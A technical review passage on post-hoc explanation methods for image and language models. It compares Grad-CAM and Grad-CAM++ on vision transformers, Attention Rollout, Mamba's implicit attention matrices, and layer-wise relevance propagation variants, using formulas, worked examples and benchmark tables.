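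A heatmap that localizes an object poorly may still be faithful to the model, and the evidence on Grad-CAM's faithfulness is mixed. One of the benchmark's measures, which hides features and tracks the change in output, gave Grad-CAM 0.114 on EfficientViT-B2 and only 0.013 on ViT-B/16, but it did not reliably separate the methods. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026), which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to these transformers, instead compared heatmaps with Shapley values. These estimate each image segment's average effect on the output as segments are added in random orders. Over 50 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with the Shapley values was 0.515 on a small Swin model and 0.077 on EfficientViT-B2, where Integrated Gradients reached 0.281. This suggests that Grad-CAM's heatmaps on EfficientViT-B2, besides missing the object, poorly reflect how much each segment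 affects the output.

### Does EfficientViT have a feature map?

The two papers share four authors but disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. According to *HiLRP*, linear attention leaves the model with no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark paper, Nishankar and colleagues checked the model's output and found a 7 × 7 map, the same size as those of Swin and PVT-v2.

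The benchmark is right, because linear attention changes how tokens exchange information but still returns one vector per position. *HiLRP* also reports a Pointing Game score of 0.55 for Grad-CAM on EfficientViT, and Grad-CAM could not have produced a heatmap without a feature map. Grad-CAM is defined on EfficientViT but performs badly there, so it passes the first of the three tests of portability and fails the third.

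Nishankar and colleagues attribute the problem to the contents of the map. They measured how much feature strength varied across positions in 20 images. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin. They argue that linear attention lets every position draw on the whole image, which makes the features more uniform and causes Grad-CAM to produce a sharp peak in the wrong place.

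The measurement is useful, but the explanation is incomplete. Every position in ViT-B/16 can also draw on the whole image, and Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on that model. It is also not clear why flat features would produce sharp peaks, yet Grad-CAM's heatmaps were more concentrated for the two EfficientViT models than for any of the other six. Positive and negative weights may nearly cancel across a flat map, leaving only a few cells with a small positive remainder after the ReLU. Testing this would require examining the map before the ReLU, which the benchmark did not do.

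### Grad-CAM++ and its denominator

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) aims to fix a different weakness: Grad-CAM averages gradients over the whole map, so a feature that covers a small area gets a small weight. In the paper's example, three feature maps of 80 positions each respond to parts of an object at 15, 4 and 2 positions. If the gradient is 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, and the smaller parts fade from the heatmap. The same can happen when an image contains several objects of one class.

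Grad-CAM++ drops negative gradients and gives every position its own coefficient c. With g for the gradient at a position, the weight of map k becomes

wₖ = Σᵢⱼ cₖ(i, j) · ReLU(gₖ(i, j)).

To find c, Chattopadhyay and colleagues put these weights into CAM's equation for the class score and differentiated twice with respect to one activation. That gives

c = Y″ / (2Y″ + Y‴ · ΣA),

where Y″ and Y‴ are the second and third derivatives of the score with respect to that activation, and ΣA is the sum of the activations in the map. They then took Y to be the exponential of the ordinary class score and assumed that the layers above are linear or use ReLU. The higher derivatives become powers of g, so a single backward pass is enough:

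c = g² / (2g² + g³ · ΣA) = 1 / (2 + g · ΣA).

Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, pointed out the simpler form on the right and found that most software uses it. They also showed that the derivation is unsound, because it treats c as a constant when c depends on the activations. They compared this to solving cx = x² by differentiating both sides, which gives c = 2x instead of the correct c = x.

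On a convolutional network the error makes little difference. For one image on VGG-16, most values of g · ΣA lay between −0.2 and 0.15, so c stayed between about 0.48 and 0.53. With c nearly constant, Grad-CAM++ is almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients dropped. Lerma and Lucas think this explains why Grad-CAM++ often outperforms Grad-CAM on convolutional networks.

They also found that c becomes enormous when g · ΣA is close to −2. Over 10,000 images, c ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000. These extremes should do no harm on a layer that has passed through ReLU, because its activations are never negative and g · ΣA can be near −2 only if g is negative. Grad-CAM++ multiplies c by ReLU(g), which is zero in that case.

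Transformers lack that protection. The layer that users normally choose in ViT-B/16 contains normalized vectors, whose entries can be positive or negative, so ΣA can be negative while g is positive. If g = 0.01 and ΣA = −199, the denominator is 0.01 and c is 100, a very large weight. If a slight change to the image then moves ΣA by about 1%, to −201, the denominator becomes −0.01 and c becomes −100.

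The benchmark's results fit this account. Nishankar and colleagues slightly altered 100 images per model and measured how much each heatmap changed. Lower values mean more stable heatmaps.

| Model | Grad-CAM, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++, median (mean) | Grad-CAM++ images with no usable map |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.26 (0.32) | 0.19 (0.21) | 0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.24 (0.27) | 2.03 (18.1) | 12 |
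| Swin-B | 0.18 (0.20) | 0.18 (0.20) | 0 |
| PVT-v2-B2 | 0.15 (0.20) | 0.15 (0.18) | 0 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.25 (0.29) | 0.77 (1.53) | 78 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.20 (0.23) | 0.22 (0.25) | 0 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.89 (1.49) | 0.71 (276) | 16 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.86 (1.48) | 0.84 (1.94) | 10 |

On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++'s median score was eight times Grad-CAM's. The mean was far higher still because a few images changed drastically, with the worst scoring 523. A denominator that is occasionally close to zero would produce this pattern. On EfficientViT-B1, a single image accounted for the mean of 276, and the median was lower than Grad-CAM's. MaxViT-S may be the worst case, since Grad-CAM++ gave a constant, uninformative map for 78 of the 100 images.

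Nishankar and colleagues also blame the denominator but explain its behaviour differently, arguing that global attention adds many terms of varying sign to its sum, while attention within windows adds only a few. The formula does not support this, because the sum covers every activation in the feature map whatever attention the model uses, and the third derivative that multiplies it is the same for every term. The usual software also doesn't compute third derivatives.

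The signs of g and ΣA are a better starting point, but they can't fully explain the instability, because Swin's final vectors also have entries of both signs and Grad-CAM++ is stable there. Swin's averaging gives every position the same gradient, wₖ/Z, so g · ΣA equals wₖ times the map's average activation. This product evidently stays away from −2. In ViT-B/16 the gradient differs from patch to patch, so the product has many more chances to fall near −2.

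### Layers, software and settings

The stability figures also depend on the software. Grad-CAM's mean on ViT-B/16 was 1.94 in the benchmark's main run, which used a public CAM library and 1,000 images, but 0.27 in the 100-image run above, which used a small reimplementation. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the difference to the software and the choice of layer, but they describe the layer the same way for both runs, so the software is the likelier cause. Grad-CAM++ was much less stable than Grad-CAM in both runs.

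Input scaling may also matter. For the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues normalized every image with the same standard ImageNet statistics. In *HiLRP*, they used each model's own statistics and warned that the wrong ones can severely reduce a model's accuracy and invalidate its explanations. If ViT-B/16 expects different scaling, its benchmark scores may partly reflect incorrectly scaled inputs.

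*HiLRP* reports Pointing Game scores for the same eight models, but it cannot settle the matter because its scores probably come from the same run as the benchmark's. It describes a run on 100 images with model-specific scaling, yet all 16 of its Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ scores for those models match the benchmark's to two decimal places. If the run is the same, only one set of Pointing Game results shows the collapse on EfficientViT-B2.

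## Attention maps: rewriting other models so that they have one

Grad-CAM runs on most image models because most have a layer whose units correspond to places in the image. Methods that use attention weights are less portable, since convolutional networks and state-space models have no attention matrix. For state-space models, researchers have mostly kept the method unchanged and rewritten the model's equations to include an attention matrix.

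### Attention Rollout

In a transformer's first layer, an attention weight links two input tokens. In later layers it links two vectors that already mix information from many tokens, so a high weight on a word's position may have little to do with that word. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced Attention Rollout to trace the weights back to the input.

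1. Average the attention matrices of each layer's heads, which are attention calculations that run in parallel. Call the average W.
2. Mix W equally with the identity matrix: A = ½W + ½I. The identity represents the residual stream, which carries each token's own vector forward.
3. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, with the last layer on the left: R = A_L ⋯ A₂A₁. The entry R(i, j) estimates how much of token i's final vector comes from input token j.

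Take two tokens and two layers. In layer 1, two heads give token 1 the weights (0.1, 0.9) and (0.3, 0.7), which average to (0.2, 0.8). Suppose the other averages are (0.4, 0.6) for token 2 in layer 1, and (0.4, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.8) for the two tokens in layer 2. Mixing with the identity gives these weights:

| | Token 1 draws on (1, 2) | Token 2 draws on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.8) |
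| Layer 2 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.1, 0.9) |

Information from input token 2 can reach token 1's final vector by two paths. It can move to token 1's position in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which contributes 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, or it can stay at token 2's position in layer 1 and move in layer 2, which contributes 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Input token 2's share is therefore 0.52. The same calculation gives 0.48 for input token 1, so the two shares add up to one.

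Abnar and Zuidema tested Rollout on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a sentence's next verb is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the predicted probability of the correct answer. Over 2,000 sentences, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.71 with Rollout's scores and 0.29 with the final layer's raw attention. For DistilBERT, a pretrained language model fine-tuned here to classify sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients instead. The correlation was only 0.13 for Rollout and 0.09 for raw attention, so Rollout's large advantage did not carry over even to another transformer.

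Rollout gives the residual stream half the weight in every layer, however large the vectors are, and ignores the contents of the value vectors and the layers between the attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats the result as a description of spread through attention, not of how the hidden vectors evolve. Rollout also produces the same map for every class, as *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out, so it cannot show why a model chose "dog" over "cat".

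### Models on which Rollout is defined

Rollout needs explicit attention matrices, and it needs the same set of tokens in every layer so that the matrices can be multiplied. For image classifiers, the usual version also needs a class token, whose row of R becomes the heatmap.

Of the eight models in the 2026 image benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, only ViT-B/16 met these conditions. ResNet-50 has no attention. The other six lack a class token, and several also change their token grid partway through or use linear attention. Some of these obstacles look removable. Swin, for example, averages its final tokens, so a user could average the rows of R instead of reading one. The user could also represent each patch merging with an extra matrix. The benchmark covered only the standard method.

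On ViT-B/16, Rollout produced the most stable result of any method on any model, scoring 0.090 on Max-Sensitivity, the benchmark's stability measure. But it was poor at finding the object, scoring 0.64 on the Pointing Game, compared with 0.61 for a random point. Rollout's maps were nearly flat, which probably explains both results, since a blank map would be perfectly stable and would locate nothing.

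Rollout is also biased toward early tokens in language models that generate text. These models use a causal mask that prevents a token from attending to later ones, so every token can draw on the first, but the first can draw only on itself. Suppose token 2 attends equally to tokens 1 and 2 in every layer. After rollout averages the attention with the identity matrix, token 2 keeps 75% of its weight on itself per layer, and after ten layers only 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, remains. Rollout would attribute the other 94% to token 1, whatever the words were. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and advised users to correct for the number of tokens that each position can attend to.

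*AtMan* (2023) applied Rollout to generative models anyway, using only the attention from the target text. The maps had large artifacts at the last two image patches rather than the first ones, which the paper tentatively attributes to the causal mask. On a question-answering data set, Rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method.

### Unrolling a state-space model

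In Mamba, the coefficients A, B and C of the state-space recurrence change at each step. Starting from an empty state, the first three steps are

h₁ = B₁x₁, so y₁ = C₁B₁x₁;

h₂ = A₂B₁x₁ + B₂x₂, so y₂ = C₂A₂B₁x₁ + C₂B₂x₂;

h₃ = A₃A₂B₁x₁ + A₃B₂x₂ + B₃x₃, so y₃ = C₃A₃A₂B₁x₁ + C₃A₃B₂x₂ + C₃B₃x₃.

Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs so far. The weight that links output i to input j is

M(i, j) = CᵢAᵢAᵢ₋₁ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁Bⱼ,

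and the weights together form a matrix with zeros wherever j is later than i, like the attention matrix of a causal transformer. If every A is 0.5 and every B and C is 1, the third row is (0.25, 0.5, 1), and older inputs count for less.

*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (Ali, Zimerman and Wolf, 2024) introduced this matrix as a tool for explaining Mamba. The comparison with attention is apt because Mamba's coefficients depend on the input, so each input gets its own matrix. In earlier state-space models such as S4, the coefficients are constant, so unrolling gives the same matrix for every input.

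To apply Rollout, Ali and colleagues averaged the matrices over the model's channels (the separate entries of each token's vector), added the identity matrix, and multiplied the results across layers. They also built a class-specific version, Mamba-Attribution, which multiplies the averaged matrix by averaged gradients and keeps the positive part.

The matrix describes only the recurrence, which is one part of a Mamba block. Before it come a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, and an activation function. After it, a gate multiplies the result. Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, folded these parts into a larger matrix:

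H = (gate) × M × (activation) × (convolution).

The convolution is already a matrix. The activation function, SiLU, computes x · sigmoid(x), so they treated sigmoid(x) as a multiplier and put its values on the diagonal of a matrix. They did the same with the gate. For Mamba-2, a later version, they added another diagonal matrix for a normalization step.

Both papers tested their maps on ImageNet by hiding between 10% and 90% of the pixels and summarizing the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy should fall quickly when the most relevant pixels are hidden first and slowly when the least relevant are hidden first. Another test measured how well the maps separated objects from their backgrounds. All figures are percentages.

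| Map | Model and matrix | Most relevant hidden first (lower is better) | Least relevant hidden first (higher is better) | Object separation, pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | Vision transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 66.8 |
| Rollout | Vision Mamba, recurrence only | 18.8 | 41.9 | 71.0 |
| Rollout | Vision Mamba, larger matrix | 12.8 | 50.0 | 76.4 |
| Class-specific | Vision transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.3 |
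| Class-specific | Vision Mamba, recurrence only | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.7 |
| Class-specific | Vision Mamba, larger matrix | 11.4 | 51.3 | 79.6 |

The comparisons between the two Mamba matrices are the most informative, because the model is the same and only the explanation differs. The larger matrix did better in all of them. Comparisons with the transformer are harder to interpret because, as Ali and colleagues suggested, Mamba may be more sensitive to blacked-out patches, which would lower its accuracy in both hiding tests regardless of the map.

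Zimerman and colleagues also removed parts of the larger matrix one at a time. On a stricter measure of overlap with the object, the class-specific map scored 62.5 with every part, 62.4 without the activation function, 55.8 without the gate and 50.6 without the convolution. The recurrence alone scored 53.2, so adding the gate and activation function without the convolution made the map slightly worse.

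They derived similar matrices for four other architectures that carry information forward in a state: Griffin, RWKV, RetNet and HGRN. Besides Mamba, they measured the quality of explanations only for RWKV, where the results on film reviews were comparable to those for Mamba and for BERT, a transformer. They showed example matrices for Griffin and gave only the derivation for RetNet and HGRN.

### What survives the rewriting

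The rewritten equations give the same layer output as the originals, apart from bias terms, so Rollout can be computed on Mamba. But Rollout treats each weight as a share of the information passed between two tokens, which makes sense only if the weights are never negative and add up to one. Mamba's weights may not meet either condition. In the three-step example, the last row sums to 1.75, and changing C₃ to −1 makes the whole row negative. Multiplying negative weights from two layers gives a positive number, so Rollout can count two negative effects as support. Ali and colleagues plotted the absolute values of the matrices, which makes them look more like a transformer's. RWKV avoids the problem because its weights are exponentials divided by their sum, much like a softmax.

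Mamba also has many more matrices than a transformer, because it has one per channel instead of one per head. A tiny vision transformer has 3 heads per layer, and the comparable Vision Mamba has 384 channels. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) gives the example of a language model with 48 layers and 1,024 channels, which has about 49,000 matrices for a single text. Averaging them makes the map manageable, but weights of 1 in one channel and −1 in another average to zero even if both matter.

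Pitorro and Treviso's method, LaTIM, keeps the channels together. It follows each token's contribution as a vector through the recurrence, the gate and the output weights, and only then reduces it to a number, such as the vector's length. They tested it on models trained to copy a sequence, where the correct source for each output token is known. On Mamba-2, LaTIM's average precision was 0.86, compared with 0.49 for the averaged matrices. On the original Mamba the gap was smaller, 0.41 against 0.36, though another way of reducing the vectors to numbers raised LaTIM's score to 0.47.

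LaTIM's split is approximate on the original Mamba, because the convolution adds neighbouring tokens before the SiLU activation function, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso made the split exact by removing the activation function and retraining. They report that the altered model performed as well as the original, but it is a different model, as were the networks that Zhou and colleagues altered for class activation mapping.

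Memory can also be an obstacle. Trędowicz and colleagues calculated that storing every matrix for a 16-frame clip in VideoMamba would take 1.3 terabytes, so they left the approach out of their comparison. But rollout needs only the average over channels, so software could add up the matrices one channel at a time without storing them all. Computing them would still take time that grows with the square of the clip's length.

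A more basic limitation is that the matrix treats its own coefficients as fixed. In Mamba, a token influences the output partly by changing A, B, C and the gate, and the matrix leaves out that influence. The gate strongly affects predictions in at least one model, VideoMamba. Trędowicz and colleagues ran one video clip through it with the gate values fixed to those from another clip. The model predicted the second clip's class in 88% of pairs on one data set and 92% on another. When they instead transplanted the coefficients that control the recurrence, the figure was at most 2%. They used only 40 pairs per data set and did not test explanation maps, but the result is consistent with the improvement that Zimerman and colleagues got from including the gate. It also suggests that Zimerman and colleagues' larger matrix misses some of the tokens' influence, because it applies the gate as a multiplier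 without tracing which tokens set its value.

### Do attention weights explain outputs?

Even a perfect port of Rollout would face the older dispute over whether attention counts as explanation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this dispute to two papers from 2019. Jain and Wallace argued that attention is not explanation, partly because very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that this does not rule attention out, and that the answer depends on what one expects of an explanation.

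The formula for attention supports some of the scepticism, because a token's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. A token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while one with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5, yet the attention map ranks the first token far higher. In Abnar and Zuidema's verb experiment, raw attention in the third and fourth layers had a slightly negative average correlation with the effect of removing words.

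Abnar and Zuidema accepted that attention and explanation differ, and offered Rollout as a tool for visualization and debugging. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues object that the Mamba versions inherit the weaknesses of attention-based explanations, which is one reason they adapted layer-wise relevance propagation instead. The hiding tests above show that attention-based maps can carry useful information about a model, but not that an attention weight measures a token's effect.

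### Fast kernels and hybrid models

Transformers do not always have an attention matrix in memory either. The matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens, so its memory use grows with the square of the input length (*Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks*, 2026). For 100,000 tokens, one head's full matrix has 10 billion entries, or 20 gigabytes at two bytes each. Fast attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, avoid storing the full matrix by processing it in blocks and keeping only running totals. To read the weights, a user has to switch to a slower code path that builds the matrix, or recompute the rows of interest. In practice, explaining a long text with attention maps therefore requires extra computation on a transformer as well as on Mamba.

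Some language models contain both kinds of layer. Jamba combines transformer and Mamba layers, and RecurrentGemma combines a gated recurrence with attention to nearby tokens. Pitorro and Treviso note that such hybrids often outperform models built from one kind of layer. Several open-weight models released in 2025 mix softmax attention with linear attention. MiniMax-01 has one softmax layer for every seven linear ones, while Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear have one for every three.

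Running Rollout on only the softmax layers of a hybrid model would ignore how the other layers, which are the majority, move information between tokens. Unrolling can supply matrices for those layers, since they also update a state linearly, but these matrices are on a different scale from the softmax ones. *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs* (2026), a paper on models that process video and text, gives both formulas. Softmax weights always sum to one, while Mamba-2's shrink as the context gets older and have no fixed total. If a recurrent layer's weights for some token sum to 5, adding the identity gives the residual stream one sixth of the total, compared with half in a softmax layer. Anyone applying Rollout therefore has to choose how to rescale the matrices before multiplying them, and that choice affects how much each kind of layer contributes to the final map.

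## Layer-wise relevance propagation: from one rule per module to one rule per operation

Rollout follows the attention weights, or a substitute for them, and leaves out much of the rest of the network. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score, called relevance, back through every operation. Bach and colleagues introduced it in 2015 for convolutional networks. Other researchers later extended it to recurrent networks, transformers and state-space models (a history recounted by Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*), and each extension needed new rules.

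### The epsilon rule

A neuron multiplies each input aᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get z. If relevance R arrives at the neuron, the epsilon rule gives input i

Rᵢ = R · aᵢwᵢ / (z + ε · sign(z)),

where ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero.

If a neuron has inputs (2, 1) and weights (3, −2), the contributions are 6 and −2, so the output is 4. If this neuron is the output being explained, its relevance R is also 4, and the inputs get 6 and −2 (ignoring ε). The negative score means that the second input lowered the output. If the neuron were deeper in the network and received a relevance of only 2, its inputs would get 3 and −1. An input that feeds several neurons gets the sum of its shares from all of them. Each neuron passes on all the relevance it receives, which is how LRP achieves conservation.

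The rule loses relevance in two places. One is the bias, a constant that many neurons add to their sum. With a bias of 1, the output above becomes 5, which splits into 6, −2 and 1 for the bias. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) notes that counting the bias as an extra neuron keeps the total intact, but the real inputs then account for only 4 of the 5. The other is ε. Contributions of 6 and −5.9 leave an output of 0.1, so without ε a relevance of 1 would turn into 60 and −59. Setting ε to 0.1 halves these to 30 and −29.5, so half of the relevance is lost.

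A variant called the gamma rule makes such near-cancellation less likely by increasing the positive weights. With γ = 0.25, the weight of 3 in the first example counts as 3.75, and the inputs get about 5.45 and −1.45 instead of 6 and −2. Both pairs add up to 4, so a user cannot choose between them based on conservation alone.

### What breaks in a transformer

In a ReLU network without biases, the epsilon rule with ε = 0 gives the same scores as gradient times input. In a transformer, the scores from gradient times input nearly cancel across a normalization step, as described earlier.

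To see why, suppose a function ignores the scale of its input, so that f(cx) = f(x) for every positive c. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c to 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = 0,

which is Euler's theorem for functions of this kind. The scores sum to zero whatever the output is. For example, dividing the vector (3, 4) by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8). The gradient of the first entry is (0.128, −0.096), so gradient times input gives 0.384 and −0.384, which cancel, although the output is 0.6. If the software treats the 5 as a constant, the gradient becomes (0.2, 0), and the scores are 0.6 and 0. In real networks, a small constant in the denominator keeps the sum from being exactly zero, and any offset that the layer adds afterwards acts as a bias.

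This affects the whole explanation because many transformers normalize the final vectors just before the classifier. All the relevance passes through that step, and if its total drops to zero there, rules that conserve the total will keep it at zero in earlier layers.

*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced the repair of holding the denominator fixed, along with the attention weights. PyTorch's "detach" command does this by changing only the backward pass. Attention then becomes a weighted sum of value vectors with fixed weights, so the epsilon rule applies. Later papers call this version CP-LRP. Its drawback is that queries and keys get no relevance, so a word that matters only because it directs attention elsewhere gets no credit.

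AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights as well, which takes two more rules. When two factors that both depend on the input are multiplied together, each gets half of the relevance. For the softmax, with inputs xᵢ, outputs sᵢ and relevance Rᵢ arriving at each output, the rule is

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (Rᵢ − sᵢ Σⱼ Rⱼ).

Arras and colleagues prove that this rule is gradient times input for the softmax. It does not conserve relevance. Suppose the inputs are 2 and 0, so the attention weights are 0.881 and 0.119, and these weights have relevance 3 and 1. The first input gets 2 × (3 − 0.881 × 4), or about −1.05, and the second gets 0, so the total relevance changes from 4 to about −1.05. The justification is that a softmax still produces equal weights when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output does not come from the inputs and behaves like a bias.

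LRP is meant to guarantee that relevance is conserved. In an ablation by Nishankar and colleagues, however, AttnLRP's softmax rule kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 when they held the attention weights fixed. The softmax rule does explain more of the attention mechanism, and it located objects better on a standard vision transformer.

### The best rule depends on the model family

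Arras and colleagues compared the two versions on 29,000 sentences in which a language model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. They explained the difference between the scores of the two verb forms and counted an explanation as a hit if either of its two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the verb's subject. They also tested ALTI-Logit, which splits the output score among the model's attention and feed-forward blocks and traces only the attention part back to the tokens.

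| Model | LRP, attention fixed | AttnLRP | ALTI-Logit | Gradient | Gradient times input | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.688 | 0.775 | – | 0.775 | 0.292 | 0.080 |
| BERT-large | 0.560 | 0.641 | – | 0.555 | 0.212 | 0.080 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.867 | 0.592 | 0.262 | 0.277 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.823 | 0.779 | 0.885 | 0.579 | 0.321 | 0.277 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 | 0.365 | 0.241 |
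| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.747 | 0.885 | 0.614 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did best on the Llama models by a wide margin, but came third on both GPT-2 models and only matched the length of the plain gradient on BERT-base. All six models are transformers built from similar parts, and Arras and colleagues say they cannot yet explain the difference. They report no ALTI-Logit results for BERT because it applies normalization after each block instead of before it, which would require a substantial redesign of the method.

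The test assumes that a faithful explanation points to the subject. This is reasonable when the model predicted the right verb, but a model can also get the grammatical number from other words.

### The repair for Mamba

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not apply to Mamba, which has no softmax attention. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues instead corrected for the three parts of Mamba, noted earlier, that stop gradient-times-input scores from adding up to the output.

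- **Activation function.** SiLU computes x · sigmoid(x). At x = 2 the output is 1.76, but gradient times input gives 2.18, because the sigmoid also changes with x. MambaLRP holds the sigmoid fixed, which restores 1.76.
- **State update.** MambaLRP holds the coefficients A, B and C fixed at each step, so the recurrence becomes an ordinary linear one.
- **Gate.** Gradient times input credits the full product to both the gate and the recurrence's output. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which leaves each factor with half.

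With fixed coefficients, the score that input j gets from output i is M(i, j)xⱼ, where M is the hidden attention matrix from the previous section. MambaLRP therefore handles the recurrence as the attention port does, but it keeps the channels separate and propagates the scores through the rest of the network. Neither method gives a token credit for changing A, B or C.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried the simpler repair on the gate, holding one factor fixed, and got worse explanations. Their decision against it also makes sense given how strongly the gate affected predictions in the VideoMamba experiment. A rule that treated the gate as a constant would give it no relevance.

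The MambaLRP paper checks conservation on a 130-million-parameter language model and a vision model by plotting the sum of the scores against the output. With gradient times input, the sum was far from the output on both models. With MambaLRP it was close, and the paper attributes the remaining gap to biases. This is one of the more convincing ports covered so far, because its repairs follow from a diagnosis of what went wrong and its explanations did well in the VideoMamba tests.

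### Keeping the software up to date

Most LRP software attaches its rules to modules, the named building blocks of a PyTorch model. Captum, a general explanation library for PyTorch, picks a default rule according to a module's type unless the user supplies one. If a module has no default rule and the user hasn't supplied one, the procedure stops. Zennit, a library devoted to LRP and similar methods, also uses "canonizers" to rewrite some modules into a standard form before any rule applies, as described in Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*. A typical use is to merge a normalization step into the convolution before it.

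Nishankar and colleagues report that classic LRP could not run on any of the modern vision backbones they tested. The limitation is more in the available software than in the mathematics, because rules for transformers exist but must be connected to each model's code.

For AttnLRP, a toolbox called LXT does that work. Its supported models include Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. In *Always Keep Your Promises*, Lee and Millan Arias (2025) complain that each model needs its own copied and modified implementation. A newer version of LXT takes a lighter approach, replacing parts of the model's code at runtime, but the replacements still have to match the code of each model family. The toolbox's page lists the exact versions of PyTorch and the model library that its developers tested.

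Even when LXT supports a model, the method can run and still produce a poor explanation. According to LXT's page, attributions for Qwen 3 are skewed toward the first token. The page has no such warning for Qwen 2.

### DynamicLRP: rules for tensor operations

DynamicLRP, released by Lee and Millan Arias in December 2025, attaches rules to basic operations rather than to modules. When PyTorch runs a model, it records these operations, such as additions, matrix multiplications and reshapes, as nodes in a computation graph. New modules appear all the time, but nearly all of them combine the same operations. DynamicLRP has rules for 47 operations and needs no changes to the model.

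They found that these rules cover 31,440 of 31,465 graph nodes (99.92%) in 15 models, including convolutional networks, language models, speech models and Mamba. The counts for the individual models add up to 600 fewer nodes, but the percentage is the same. Of the 25 uncovered nodes, 24 belong to one operation in Mamba, a variant of tensor splitting, and one belongs to the speech model Wav2Vec2.

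The percentage makes the method look slightly better than it is, because relevance moves along paths and one missing rule can block a path. Mamba-130M has 24 layers, so the 24 missing nodes are probably one per layer. Lee and Millan Arias say that existing rules could easily be extended to cover both operations, which seems right. Still, the version they tested did not fully cover the only state-space model on the list.

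#### Recovering activations that PyTorch did not store

The graph exists to compute gradients, so each node keeps only what its gradient needs. For an addition c = a + b, both derivatives are 1 and PyTorch stores neither a nor b. LRP needs them to divide the relevance. The rule that Lee and Millan Arias give for addition is

R(a) = R(c) · |a| / (|a| + |b|),

and likewise for b. If a = 3, b = 1 and the relevance is 8, then a gets 6 and b gets 2. Without a and b, the calculation cannot continue.

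DynamicLRP works around this with a placeholder for the missing values, called a promise. Suppose node A needs an activation it did not store, and the path from A toward the model's input passes through B, C and D, which stored no values either, before reaching E, which did.

1. At A, the program creates a promise and puts A's relevance on hold.
2. It moves on through B, C and D. At each node it records two functions, the node's forward operation and its relevance rule.
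3. At E, it recovers the stored output and runs the recorded forward operations on it in the order D, C, B. This rebuilds the activation that A was missing.
4. It divides A's relevance, passes the result through the recorded rules for B, C and D, and carries on from E.

The search always succeeds, because every path ends at a parameter or an input, and PyTorch keeps those.

Residual connections make this harder because they split a path in two and join it again. One branch may have to wait for a promise that depends on a node in the other branch, while that node waits for the first branch. DynamicLRP breaks this deadlock by searching ahead for the activation before propagating any relevance. Computing time still grows at the same rate as for an ordinary backward pass, and the program can save the search paths and reuse them for the next input.

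#### Faithfulness, speed and memory

Lee and Millan Arias tested two image models by hiding parts of each image in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first. The faithfulness score is the area between the two resulting curves, so a higher score is better.

| Model | Method | Faithfulness | Iterations per second | Peak memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | DynamicLRP | 1.46 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
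| ViT-B/16 | AttnLRP | 1.46 | 6.0 | 0.96 |
| ViT-B/16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | – | over 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Gradient times input | −0.003 | 59.9 | 2.1 |
| VGG16 | DynamicLRP | 1.77 | 21.8 | 2.3 |
| VGG16 | Zennit's LRP | 1.69 | 29.4 | 1.4 |
| VGG16 | SmoothGrad | 1.50 | 8.9 | 0.90 |
| VGG16 | Plain gradient | 0.73 | 156.8 | 0.89 |

DynamicLRP matched the specialized software in faithfulness but used about 65% more memory, because it needs the whole graph. It was faster than LXT on the transformer but slower than Zennit on the convolutional network. Its speed advantage over LXT may not last, because Arras and colleagues made AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast by computing it as a modified gradient times input.

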